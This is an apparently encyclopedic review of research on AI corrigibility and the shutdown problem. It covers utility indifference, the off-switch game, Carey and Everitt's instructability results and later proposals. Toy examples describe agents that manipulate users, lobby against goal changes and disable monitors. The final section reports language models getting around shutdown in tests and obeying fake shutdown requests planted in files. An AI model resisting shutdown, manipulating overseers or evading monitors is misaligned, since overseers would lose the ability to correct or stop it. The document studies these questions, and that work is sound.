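Yudkowsky thought moral uncertainty was a necessary step, since a machine can't represent the possibility that its utility function is wrong without considering other utility functions. He wanted to add the belief people hold when they reach for the switch, that the machine will get its goal wrong even after it has considered all the evidence, including their attempt to stop it.

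The difficulty is that a machine normally uses evidence to improve its conclusions, so if it learns that people want to shut it down, it takes that into account and then trusts the revised conclusion. Yudkowsky saw a resemblance to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory. Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die tomorrow in whichever city he chooses, Damascus or Aleppo. As soon as the man decides to flee to Aleppo, he has reason to think he should stay in Damascus, and if he decides to stay, he has reason to think he should flee. A correctable machine would have to doubt each of its conclusions about its goal in a similar way, except the conclusion that it should shut down. Yudkowsky offered this as a direction for research and said it wasn't clear that any decision theory provides such reasoning.

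Ordinary self-doubt would have to be extreme to have the same effect. In the example with ten candidates, suppose the machine thinks its studies may lead it to the wrong target, which would score 0. It would prefer the 20 points from shutting down to a possible 95 only if it put the chance of this error above 79 per cent.

Neth uses self-doubt for the opposite purpose, to explain why a machine might refuse to learn from people at all. The two arguments are compatible because they concern different uses of the human's answer. A machine that distrusts its own reasoning gets less from the answer if it has to interpret it and then decide for itself, but it can stop when told to without interpreting anything.

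Yudkowsky notes that researchers first found the problem while looking for an alternative to utility indifference, which doesn't have it. The compensating term works however much the agent knows about its goal, so a coffee robot with nothing left to learn would still expect a utility of 10 whether or not anyone pressed the switch.

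## Both approaches compared in one formal framework

### How far the 2016 papers are rivals

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called the interruptibility results complementary to their own because the two papers address different questions, which means the proofs in one can't contradict the proofs in the other. "The Off-Switch Game" analyzes when a robot's best policy includes letting a human turn it off. "Safely Interruptible Agents" takes the best policy as given and examines whether turning the agent off while it is learning will keep it from learning that policy.

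| | Safe interruptibility | Off-switch game |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The designers have written a correct reward function, and the agent receives rewards as it acts | The human can't write her utility function down, and the robot is unsure of it |
| Human | No model; the guarantee holds whatever triggers the interruptions | She decides according to the action's utility, perfectly or with errors |
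| Agent | Learns by trial and error and never stops exploring; an interruption temporarily replaces its policy | Maximises her expected utility in a single decision, starting from an accurate belief about it |
| What the agent learns from a press | Nothing about its task | That the action is probably bad for her |
| Guarantee | In the long run, the agent acts as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again | Waiting for a rational human is never worse than acting alone or switching off |
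| Not covered | A wrong reward function; bias early in learning | A wrong belief or model of the human; other sources of information |

The two papers' assumptions are harder to combine than their theorems. Orseau and Armstrong assume a correct reward function. A robot that knew this function and everything else relevant to the action would be the certain robot in the off-switch game, which never gains by waiting. Conversely, a learner that ignores interruptions discards the evidence that gives the uncertain robot in that game its reason to wait.

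Orseau and Armstrong want their warehouse robot to keep fetching boxes as if nobody had ever carried it in from the rain. A robot of the Berkeley kind would treat those interruptions as evidence of what the human wants. This is better than learning nothing from the interruptions if the robot's model includes the weather, because it can then learn to stay in when it rains. But a robot whose model leaves out the weather may infer that the human doesn't much want the boxes, which is worse than learning nothing.

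The papers conflict on how a machine should interpret a press of the button. A designer could give the machine two buttons, one for pauses that convey no objection and one for objections, but people would have to press the right one.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt put the main proposals into a single model. They describe safe interruptibility as a variant of utility indifference for agents that make many decisions in a row, and don't analyse it separately. Their results cover the 2015 compensating term, Taylor's causal indifference and CIRL.

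The model is a chain of five steps, each of which can affect the next. The agent makes a first decision, the human asks it to continue or shut down, the agent makes a second decision, the agent and all its subagents either shut down or don't, and the human ends up with some utility. The model separates deciding to obey from shutting down because an agent may decide to stop after it has built subagents that won't. The 2015 model did not include the human's utility. Including it lets Carey and Everitt ask whether shutdown benefits her.

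Carey and Everitt's running example is a future chatbot whose training rewards it for keeping people talking. Continuing the conversation is worth 1 to half of its users and -1 to the other half. Stopping is worth 0 to everyone. Left alone, a user asks for what is good for her, but the chatbot can manipulate her into asking for the opposite. The table gives four of the chatbot's possible policies. Carey and Everitt discuss the first and the last.

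| Policy | User who is better off stopping | User who is better off continuing | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone and obey | Asks it to stop; it stops (0) | Asks it to continue; it continues (1) | 0.5 |
| Leave her alone and always continue | Asks it to stop; it continues (−1) | Asks it to continue; it continues (1) | 0 |
| Manipulate her and obey | Asks it to continue; it continues (−1) | Asks it to stop; it stops (0) | −0.5 |
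| Manipulate her and do the opposite of what she asks | Asks it to continue; it stops (0) | Asks it to stop; it continues (1) | 0.5 |

An agent is obedient if it is certain to shut down when the human asks, whatever made her ask. The chatbot that always continues is therefore not obedient.

Obedience does little to help a user whom the chatbot has manipulated into asking for the wrong thing, as in the third row. Carey and Everitt therefore also require the human to be vigilant, meaning that she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the agent proceed would be worse for her than stopping it. She may also ask when she doesn't need to, so a person who knows little about the agent can be vigilant by always asking it to stop. If she knows the agent's plans, she can be vigilant with fewer requests.

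An agent could still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the chatbot has taken over the job of reminding a woman to take her medicine, so her utility would be -10 if the conversation continued and -100 if it stopped. If she were vigilant, she wouldn't ask it to stop, and an obedient chatbot would stay on, even though she would have been better off without it. The third condition, caution, rules this out by requiring that her average utility after shutdown be at least 0, the neutral level.

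Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it is obedient, keeps the human vigilant and is cautious. They prove that such an agent never leaves the human worse off on average. Whenever she can tell that continuing would be worse than stopping, she asks the agent to stop and it does. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. She therefore does at least as well overall as if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would be worth 0 or more to her.

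In the off-switch game, a robot that waits for a rational human meets all three conditions. So does a machine that switches itself off at once. The definition has no counterpart to the fifth of the 2015 requirements, that the agent should otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

Instructability also differs from the 2015 idea of corrigibility because it concerns behaviour. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that does not *attempt* to manipulate its programmers, and testing for attempts means finding out what the agent intends. An evaluator can test for instructability without looking inside the agent or assuming that it maximises anything. But the result holds only for a particular person and situation, since a chatbot that leaves one user vigilant may mislead another. The definition also permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating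 people into giving it more computing power. If the cure outweighs the manipulation, a vigilant human has no need to stop the agent.

### Stopping at the right time, whatever the user says

A shutdown instructable agent needs constant supervision, which is often impractical. Carey and Everitt's alternative is shutdown alignment, which requires an agent to shut down whenever continuing would be worse for the human than stopping, whether or not she asks. Every shutdown instructable agent is also shutdown aligned, but the reverse is false.

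The chatbot in the last row of the table is the counterexample. It manipulates each user into asking for the opposite of what is good for her, then does the opposite of what she asks. The two reversals cancel out, so it stops for the users who are better off stopping, continues for the others, and gives them the same average of 0.5 as the honest, obedient chatbot. It counts as shutdown aligned although it has misled every user and disobeyed every request. Its users even count as vigilant. Those who should want it to stop fail to ask, but they don't need to, because it stops anyway.

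She has lost control over the chatbot. Carey and Everitt test for this by asking what would happen if she changed her mind about what she wants. If she came to care only about being obeyed, she would gain 1 when the chatbot did as she asked and lose 1 when it didn't. She would lose 1 every time with the chatbot that reverses her requests, but would average 0 with one that always shut down, because it would do as she asked half the time.

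Alexander Turner proposed in 2020 that people want corrigible machines because such machines don't obstruct them. An agent is non-obstructive if, for a range of things the human might have wanted, she would do at least as well with it as with a machine that shuts down. Carey and Everitt proved that an agent is obedient and keeps the human vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change in her wishes and behaviour that doesn't make her less vigilant. If an agent disobeys even one possible request, they can construct wishes for which that disobedience is a disaster. The theorem doesn't require the agent to be cautious, so a non-obstructive agent may still make itself indispensable.

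Another of their theorems supports the Berkeley account. It gives conditions under which a machine can be shutdown aligned only by keeping the human vigilant and doing what she asks. The machine must be cautious, must not shut down every time, and must be able to shut down when it chooses. It must also be uncertain about her values, meaning that after a request to stop, or a lapse in her vigilance, it can never rule out that stopping is best. The chatbot that reverses requests doesn't meet this last condition, because it knows how it misled the user and can work out exactly what she would have said.

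Under these conditions, a machine whose only goal is to stop at the right time has to obey her. This guarantee is a weak form of instructability that covers requests she might really make, but not ones that could come only from outside interference. The theorem no longer applies if the machine learns enough to rule out stopping as the best action. Yudkowsky described this same limit as fully updated deference.

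### When indifference works

Carey and Everitt prove that utility indifference yields a weakly shutdown instructable agent under four conditions:

1. Any first action that is best for the agent's ordinary goal, on the assumption that nobody will ask it to stop, leaves the human vigilant.
2. Any such action also leaves the agent able to shut down completely, including its subagents.
3. Whatever the agent does, she might ask it to continue and might ask it to stop.
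4. Shutting down never does harm on average.

The designers must also set a large enough penalty for staying on after a request to stop. The first two conditions assume most of what a designer would like to prove. The compensating term gives the agent no reason to keep the human informed or to keep its helpers connected to the switch, so the theorem covers only cases in which the agent happens to do both.

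Causal indifference requires weaker assumptions. The agent prepares for both instructions as if something outside its control had set them, so it has its own reason to stay able to obey. The second condition then requires only that some obedient policy exists. The third is unnecessary, and the agent becomes fully rather than weakly shutdown instructable. But the designers must still assume that, once the penalty is large enough, the agent's best policy is cautious and leaves the human vigilant.

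Both methods fail on the same counterexample. An AI system can manipulate its operator before she decides whether to shut it down. She is equally likely to want it to continue or to stop. She asks for what she wants unless the system manipulates her, in which case she fails to ask for shutdown half the times she wants it. The system earns 1 for staying on and a small bonus, say 0.01, for manipulating her, perhaps because flattery improves its ratings.

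An agent with the compensating term plans as if she will let it continue, so it compares 1.01 with 1 and manipulates her. A causally indifferent agent does the same, since the bonus counts in the case where an outside force makes her say "continue" and nothing in the other case offsets it. Both agents then obey her. If continuing is worth 1 to her when she wants it and −3 when she doesn't, she gets an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = −0.25, compared with 0.5 if the system had left her alone. (The result of −0.25 is Carey and Everitt's. The utility formula printed in their diagram gives a different average, apparently because of a slip, and these payoffs reproduce the result.)

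A larger penalty for ignoring her wouldn't help, because neither agent ever ignores her. Both manipulate her to get the bonus, not to stay on, and the missed requests are a side effect.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, distinguishes two kinds of incentive. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over something if it can gain by influencing it, and an impact incentive if pursuing its goal influences that thing at all, even as a side effect. Indifference removes the instrumental control incentive over the human's request, but the flattery is an example of an impact incentive. Carey's earlier games had the same weakness, since his indifferent machine avoided the button to gain 0.01.

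### When CIRL works

A CIRL agent maximises the human's utility, so it gains nothing from a bonus that harms her. Carey and Everitt prove that the agent is shutdown aligned if it knows her values by its second decision, can shut down when it chooses to, and knows everything she knows about the situation, and if she never asks for shutdown when continuing would be better.

These conditions are hard to reconcile with the theorem that derives obedience from alignment. To be aligned, the machine has to know the human's values, but to be obedient, it must be unable to rule out that she is right whenever she asks it to stop. A machine that knows her values would know when such a request was wrong, so it can meet both conditions only if every request is correct. This repeats the off-switch game's assumption of a rational human in a model with a much wider choice of actions.

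The counterexample for CIRL uses two possible humans and a machine that can manipulate either. In a simplified version, an assistant can cook soup, cook curry or shut down, and a woman is equally likely to want each of these. The right dish is worth 1 to her, a wrong dish −1, and shutting down 0. If the assistant doesn't manipulate her, she says what she wants and it does what she says. She then gets 1 if she wants either dish and 0 if she wants it to shut down, an average of 0.67.

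Manipulation adds 0.1 whenever the assistant cooks, perhaps because a white lie saves her some time, but it also makes her ask for something she doesn't want. The first type asks for the next item on a circular list of shutdown, soup and curry, so she asks for curry when she wants soup and for shutdown when she wants curry. The second type moves two places along the list. If the assistant knows which type she is, it can undo the shift, and she gets 0 when she wants shutdown and 1.1 when she wants soup or curry, an average of 0.73.

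With these numbers, the assistant manipulates her if it is more than 95 per cent sure of her type. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure she is the first type, but she is the second. If she wants it to shut down, she asks for curry and it cooks soup. If she wants soup, she asks it to shut down and it cooks curry. If she wants curry, she asks for soup and it shuts down. Her average is −0.6, which is worse than having no assistant. Leaving her alone and doing what she says is worth 0.67 with either type.

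(In Carey and Everitt's printed version the bonus is 1 instead of 0.1. A wrong guess would then average 0, although they report −2/3.)

By CIRL's measure, an assistant that is 99 per cent sure, and right to be, serves her better by manipulating her, which earns her 0.72 on average, more than 0.67. She loses only if its confidence is misplaced. But in that case nothing she says can reveal the mistake, because the assistant interprets all her requests through its model of how she distorts them, and it overrides a request to shut down. The honest policy works even if the assistant doesn't know which type she is.

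### An algorithm that depends on human values

In 2023, no existing method led a system to accept correction in every plausible toy example, and Carey repeated this assessment in his 2024 thesis. Carey and Everitt therefore proposed an algorithm that picks the policy with the most reward among those that are obedient, keep the human vigilant and are cautious. The reward can be anything, including a mistaken one. In the chatbot example, the reward for talking time favours never stopping. But only the honest, obedient policy, of the four in the table, meets all three conditions, so the algorithm would choose it.

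If any policy meets the conditions, the algorithm is certain to return one that does, since the conditions are the definition of shutdown instructability. But checking them requires the person's true utility function. Whether she is vigilant depends on when continuing would be worse for her than stopping, and whether the machine is cautious depends on how much stopping would harm her. Designers who had that function could tell the machine to maximise it, and would have little need for a shutdown instruction, except perhaps in case she changed her mind. A corrigible machine was meant to protect people from errors in the utility function, so Carey and Everitt accept that an algorithm that takes the true function as an input isn't a satisfactory solution.

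Carey and Everitt hope that designers can approximate the two conditions, vigilance and caution. To keep people vigilant, designers might have AI advisers debate a plan's merits, train the machine to explain the plan's consequences, or use interpretability tools to detect lies. To make the machine cautious, they might penalise it for large or irreversible effects. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short, because their theorem requires vigilance with probability 1.

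Obedience doesn't depend on human values, but the machine still has to understand what shutting down means. Cutting its power may be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, and ineffective if it has delegated its work to other agents. Ideally, the machine would stop influencing the world and hand control back responsibly.

These results also limit what indifference can offer a designer who doesn't want to define human values. The compensating term doesn't include the human's true utility, but whether the agent's neutrality about the button protects anyone still depends on that utility. Of the conditions for protection, the first concerns vigilance and the fourth concerns harm from stopping. A designer can therefore build an indifferent agent without a theory of human values, but to show that it is safe, she has to make some judgement about what would harm its users and whether they would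 notice.

If she gets that judgement wrong, the agent may still stop whenever someone tells it to, as it did in the counterexample, and the harm comes from people not knowing they should tell it to stop. With CIRL, the judgement about human values is made inside the machine, and a mistake can lead it to continue after a user has asked it to stop.

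## What later researchers took from each approach

Researchers who kept objective uncertainty have worked mainly on making assistance games solvable, because a machine's uncertainty about its goal is useful only if the machine can compute how to act on it. Those who kept indifference have extended it to repeated corrections or looked for a similar neutrality about shutdown that an agent could learn. Some recent designs borrow the off-switch game but give the machine a different reason to wait for the human's decision.

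### Assistance games that a robot can solve

Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* made objective uncertainty the basis of a general programme for AI, with assistance games (CIRL) as its formal model. Solving such a game exactly takes too long in all but very small problems, because the robot has to plan over every belief it might come to hold about the human's goal.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games that a robot can solve quickly and exactly. In its example, a human and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the human wants one of two four-block shapes, one tall and one low. After placing one block each, they have a column two blocks high. The low shape needs the next block at the side, while the tall shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

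A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person it works with acts as if she were alone. Someone building the tall shape alone would place the side block first half the time, so a side block is only weak evidence for the low shape. If the robot starts out 75 per cent sure of the tall shape and she places a block at the side, its confidence falls to 60 per cent, and it puts the last block on top. If she places a block on top instead, it puts the last block at the side. She gets the tall shape either way, even if she wanted the low one. This happens whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the tall shape, and assuming that she is more rational doesn't help.

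Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot also takes into account that the human knows it is watching. If she wanted the tall shape, she could show this by placing a block on top, so a block at the side suggests the low shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning leads to an optimal joint strategy if the players can match each goal to an action that reveals it. The human in the 2016 paperclip example taught her robot in much the same way.

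Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call their robot corrigible because the human can steer it to any goal on its list, whatever it believed at first. This is narrower than the 2015 idea of corrigibility, because the block game has no off switch and the human can't steer the robot to a goal that its designers left off the list. Earlier critics had pointed out that inferring a goal from the human's actions depends on the human trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such inference makes a robot more responsive to the human's actions even if the human isn't teaching.

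*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that let a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly each learn a nearly optimal policy. Results like these weaken the objection that assistance games are too computationally hard to solve. They don't address Carey's or Yudkowsky's objections, which apply even to a machine that solves its game perfectly.

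### An agent whose goal people can keep changing

Soares and colleagues designed their compensating term for a single press of one button. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, wanted people to be able to correct an agent's goal every time they found a mistake in it. He based his design on Armstrong's indifference methods and described the off-switch game as a notable alternative.

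Holtman's agent has two reward functions. The outer one never changes, and it looks up the inner one, which authorised people can replace through an input terminal. Each time they do, the agent receives a one-off correction that offsets any reward it expects to lose or gain from the change. Armstrong and O'Rourke used the same correction for their "seamless transition".

He tested the design on a simulated car factory. At first the agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After its sixth step, people decide they prefer electric cars and change the reward for a petrol car to −2. In one step the agent can build ten cars of either kind, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby against the change.

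Without the correction, the agent earns 18 from a step of lobbying but only 10 from a step after the change. If each step of lobbying delays the change by one step, the agent gains 8. With the correction, it loses nothing when the change comes. With 19 steps remaining, and ignoring the discount on later rewards, the agent would have expected 380 under the old function and expects 190 under the new one, so it receives a correction of 190. Lobbying would therefore only lose the agent a petrol car. In Holtman's simulations, the agent without the correction lobbied whenever this had any effect, and with enough influence it prevented the change altogether. The agent with the correction never lobbied.

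Holtman proved that his agent always acts as if its current inner reward function will never change, so it has the same blind spots as the 2015 agent, including the one for subagents. He acknowledged that it might fail to protect the terminal from attackers, and that it might dismantle any of its own equipment that its current goal doesn't require, even if its next goal would. He therefore presented the terminal as one layer of safety, for engineers to combine with others that fail in different ways.

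### Preferences only between lives of the same length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley started from the proofs in the 2015 paper, which covered agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), proved three theorems that apply to a wider class of agents. Roughly, they state that:

- An agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
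- An agent that discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- An agent patient enough to be useful will accept losses now to influence the button later, and a more patient agent will accept larger losses.

The coffee robot shows why the second theorem holds. A shutdown reward of exactly 10 made it neutral, but changing the day's order alone gave it a preference again.

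Thornley treated the theorems as a guide for designers, since a safe agent has to violate at least one of their conditions. He then proposed giving up completeness. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them, in which case any small improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. Many people's preferences are incomplete. Someone may be unable to choose between a career in law and one in music, and still be unable to choose after the law firm adds £100 to its offer.

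Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. A coffee robot trained this way prefers making six cups before a noon shutdown to making five. It has no preference between making five cups before a noon shutdown and making ten before an evening one, and adding cups to either option doesn't create a preference.

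Suppose the robot can give up one cup in the morning to make shutdown at noon much less likely.

| Robot's choice | If shut down at noon | If shut down in the evening | Average number of cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 5 cups (probability 0.9) | 10 cups (probability 0.1) | 5.5 |
| Resist shutdown | 4 cups (probability 0.1) | 9 cups (probability 0.9) | 8.5 |

A robot that maximises the average resists shutdown. Thornley's robot compares the options separately for each shutdown time, and it allows shutdown because doing so gives it one more cup in both cases. More generally, he proved that under some further conditions, such an agent never accepts a loss merely to change when it will be shut down.

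Thornley argues that choosing at random between lives of different lengths would not make the robot resist shutdown half the time, because a competent agent never gives any shutdown time a probability of exactly zero. Its real choices are therefore like the one in the table, where both options could lead to either time and only the probabilities differ.

The neutrality of Thornley's agent resembles utility indifference, but the agent plans differently. The agents described by Soares and colleagues and by Holtman plan as if shutdown or a change of goal will never come. Thornley's agent plans as if it can't affect the probability of shutdown at each moment. Because that probability can be high, the agent can avoid starting a week-long job if it is likely to be shut down by tonight. His proposal also includes a training method in which the agent chooses how long to run before shutdown. It gets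 less reward each time it repeats a length it has already chosen, and it can't remember its earlier choices.

The main drawback is recklessness. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working legally or steal $2. It earns another $100 if it is still running afterwards, which has a 99 per cent chance of happening if it works and a 1 per cent chance if it steals. Working brings in $100 on average and stealing $3, but the agent steals because, for any given shutdown time, stealing brings in $1 more. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down and retrain it not to steal.

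His agent can also manage the news, for instance by building a robot that will resist shutdown only if a coin lands a certain way. He expects the effort such schemes take to discourage most of them. Hudson objects that the approach can reduce performance and still doesn't ensure corrigibility, because the agent gives full weight to surviving a shutdown command even if that is extremely unlikely.

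### Letting the agent refuse, then paying it as if it had

Hudson's own proposal changes almost any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts shutdown and other updates. The designers first attach a yes-or-no choice to every action, which lets the agent refuse updates without giving anything up. The agent then has no reason to use resources to block the button. Next, the designers replace its goal with one that scores each action by the total reward the agent would expect under the old goal if it took that action and refused all updates. The new goal also adds a small bonus, δ, for accepting updates.

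The table shows the effect in the off-switch gridworld of Leike and colleagues.

| Action | Score under the original goal | Score under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refusing shutdown | 42 | 42 |
| Direct route, accepting shutdown | −29 | 42 + δ |
| Route over the button, refusing shutdown | 38 | 38 |
| Route over the button, accepting shutdown | 38 | 38 + δ |

The best action under the new goal is to take the direct route and accept shutdown, as the designers want.

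Like Armstrong's 2010 design, the new goal values shutdown by what would have happened if the signal had failed. But Hudson's agent receives its score as soon as it chooses an action, and that score is its only objective, so it has no later rewards to protect and can't raise the score by tampering with its goal afterwards. The method also works if the agent models itself and its shutdown signal as part of the world. Hudson thinks Holtman's design fails in that case, as safe interruptibility does.

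Hudson proves that the new goal doesn't reduce performance as long as nobody sends an update. For subagents, he adds a large penalty for creating any agent that isn't itself corrigible. The penalty requires the designers to know which actions would create such an agent, and he doesn't attempt a full definition.

In his first experiment, an agent had to cross two tiles, each with a 90 per cent chance of shutting it down. Only one tile was an official shutdown channel, and each tile had a button that disabled it. The designers wanted the agent to disable only the unofficial tile. Over 64 training runs, agents with the new goal accepted the official shutdown 89 per cent of the time, close to the maximum possible. No other type of agent exceeded 10 per cent. When the official tile was off, the agents with the new goal always reached their target.

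Hudson hard-coded agents to accept official shutdowns, but they disabled the official tile in 62 per cent of runs, and in 80 per cent when the unofficial tile was already off. Carey had predicted this behaviour in 2017, when his hard-coded machine took a detour around the button. The results for Hudson's other agents are weaker evidence about incentives. One type earned 128 for shutting down and only 32 for reaching the target, yet it accepted shutdown in 9 per cent of runs, so its training had evidently not taught it to do what its rewards favoured.

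In another experiment, agents picked fruit, and a supervisor could change an agent's goal when it picked unripe fruit. Agents with the new goal accepted 98 per cent of these changes, while ordinary agents accepted 5 per cent. Agents given a large reward for accepting changes accepted 96 per cent, but they often ignored ripe fruit next to them to look for fruit that would get them updated.

Hudson also described the new goal to three language models in their instructions. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they meant to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, models with the ordinary goal did so 73 per cent of the time, and those with the new goal 1 per cent. Hudson had changed only how the models responded to being caught, and they still cheated in about 92 per cent of cases.

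The transformation doesn't remove Carey's problem, because an agent with the new goal will still avoid the button if doing so helps even slightly with the original goal. Hudson concedes that an agent might prevent shutdown as a side effect, and that designers must make disrupting the update channel at least slightly worse for the agent than leaving it alone. He adds that an agent that accepts any official update will also accept one that serves a few people's private interests.

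### Ranking obedience above the task

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, combine the Berkeley account with Thornley's. They keep the off-switch game's result that a robot will defer to a human who makes mistakes only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. Like Thornley, they drop the assumption that preferences are complete, but they drop it for the human rather than the machine.

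Companies often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Someone who can't compare them still has to pick one, and may pick the other next time. A robot that assumes she can compare any two options will mistake the change for an error, and a robot that considers her unreliable has less reason to wait for her decision. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want robots to allow for options that people can't compare.

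Benavoli and colleagues start their treatment of shutdown with a new proof of Thornley's results. If a robot adds a fixed value for shutting down to the value of its task, it will sometimes resist shutdown or seek it at the wrong time, whatever the fixed value is. Benavoli and colleagues instead make the value of shutting down depend on the human's instruction, and they give obedience lexical priority. The robot compares its options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. If obedience were worth 1,000 cups, a coffee robot would ignore a shutdown order to deliver 1,001. With lexical priority, no number of cups could outweigh obedience, which is why such utilities are called non-Archimedean. Benavoli and colleagues admit that such a ranking would be hard for a machine to learn from examples of people's preferences.

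The ranking also has to cover interference with the instruction itself. A robot can be equally obedient whether it is told to stop or to continue, so its preference between the two depends on the task, which it can usually do better if told to continue.

Nayebi ranks waiting for the human's decision first and the ordinary task last. In between, he places objectives for keeping the shutdown switch usable, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects.

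Nayebi keeps the off-switch game, in the version by Garber and colleagues, but his machine waits because it is scored for waiting rather than because it is uncertain. With these objectives, even the confident Rob would ask an unreliable Alice before booking her hotel. Fully updated deference isn't a problem for this machine, since it has the same reason to wait after it has learned everything about her preferences. Nayebi also argues that utility indifference and safe interruptibility left out honesty and the obedience of subagents, both of which he wanted to guarantee.

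The drawback is that the machine waits whenever it can. A household robot of this kind would ask before rinsing each plate, however sure it was of the answer. Nayebi proved that a machine can meet the shutdown requirements and still leave people worse off on average, for example if they approve harmful actions. To rule this out, he has to assume a vigilant human and a harmless shutdown, much as Carey and Everitt did. He also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every agent an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever break the rules, although engineers can check an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps.

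### Machines that want to be switched off

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson drop the requirement that a machine shouldn't seek shutdown, and propose building machines whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a machine has no reason to resist its off switch. If it became dangerously capable, it would probably use its abilities to switch itself off, which would also warn its developers.

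*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) discusses an earlier design with the same effect, in which every state has a negative reward except shutdown, which has a reward of zero. An agent that knows this will shut down as soon as it can, so it is fairly safe but not very useful. People could make it work by withholding shutdown until it finishes a task, but it would have a reason to threaten them instead if that were easier than working. Soares and colleagues included their third requirement to rule out this kind of behaviour, and Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can manage the risk.

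### Whether the remedies are worth their cost

Thorstad doubts that the problem is as hard as these proposals suggest. He asks a narrower question than the one in the 2015 and 2016 papers, namely whether it would be difficult to build a competent machine that stops on request when it is about to cause an existential catastrophe. He concludes that the formal arguments don't show that it would be difficult without substantial further assumptions.

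Thornley's theorems assume that an agent cares only about outcomes, not about whether it has tampered with the shutdown button. Thorstad replies that an agent with some respect for people would distinguish between stopping when asked and disabling the button after being asked. Such an agent might generally prefer to keep running but still prefer to stop once someone has told it to.

He also criticises a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about situations an agent never met in training. They assume the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. For any such function that favours shutdown, they can construct another by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent cares enough about the future, the new function favours staying on. The more such states there are, the less likely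 the agent is to accept shutdown.

Thorstad answers that someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes probably won't steal an unattended albino snake, even though she has never seen one and could misbehave in many ways. Current AI systems also apply general lessons to new cases, so he finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible.

This is a strong objection to using the theorems as forecasts. It matters less to designers, who can use Thornley's theorems to find out which conditions a safe agent must violate, however common dangerous agents are. Designers may also want a machine to stop because of problems far less serious than catastrophe, such as a badly written goal that makes it waste money.

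Thorstad also complains that the remedies make machines less useful. He discusses experiments in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in gridworlds without preferring longer episodes to shorter ones. The agents scored close to the maximum for neutrality and for the share of available coins they collected in episodes of each length. But suppose an episode lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button if this lets it collect more coins. A neutral agent chooses at random between the short and long episodes, however many coins the long one offers.

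Thorstad compares this agent to a man who decides not to pay his taxes because he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail. The man forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley answers such examples by saying that this reasoning is a mistake only for someone who prefers one outcome to the other, and that his agents have no preference between a long life and a short one. This defends the agent's rationality, but its owner still loses the coins. However, in this gridworld the agent gets the extra coins by delaying its own shutdown, which is the behaviour the training is supposed to remove. An owner who wants more coins could extend the episode herself.

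### Shutdown in today's language models

In the January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct it or shut it down. Anthropic reasons that imperfect training may have given Claude bad values without Claude knowing it. This resembles the case for objective uncertainty, but Anthropic wants Claude to honour the request even when it is confident in its own judgement. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models from adopting self-preservation or shutdown avoidance as goals of their own.

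Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4 still resisted in 2 per cent of runs. According to Benavoli and colleagues, most models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt normally takes precedence.

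Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that the three models they tested stopped resisting shutdown once clearer instructions explained how to comply, which was to keep requesting problems. The models also complied when told that a more capable system would replace them.

The low rates of resistance in *ShutdownMod* came from tests in which models could check whether a shutdown request was genuine. Biyani and colleagues found that without that check, failures to comply on one set of tasks rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent for Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0 to 23 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5. They also planted fake shutdown requests in files that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely ignored a genuine request, stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, while Qwen stopped for none.
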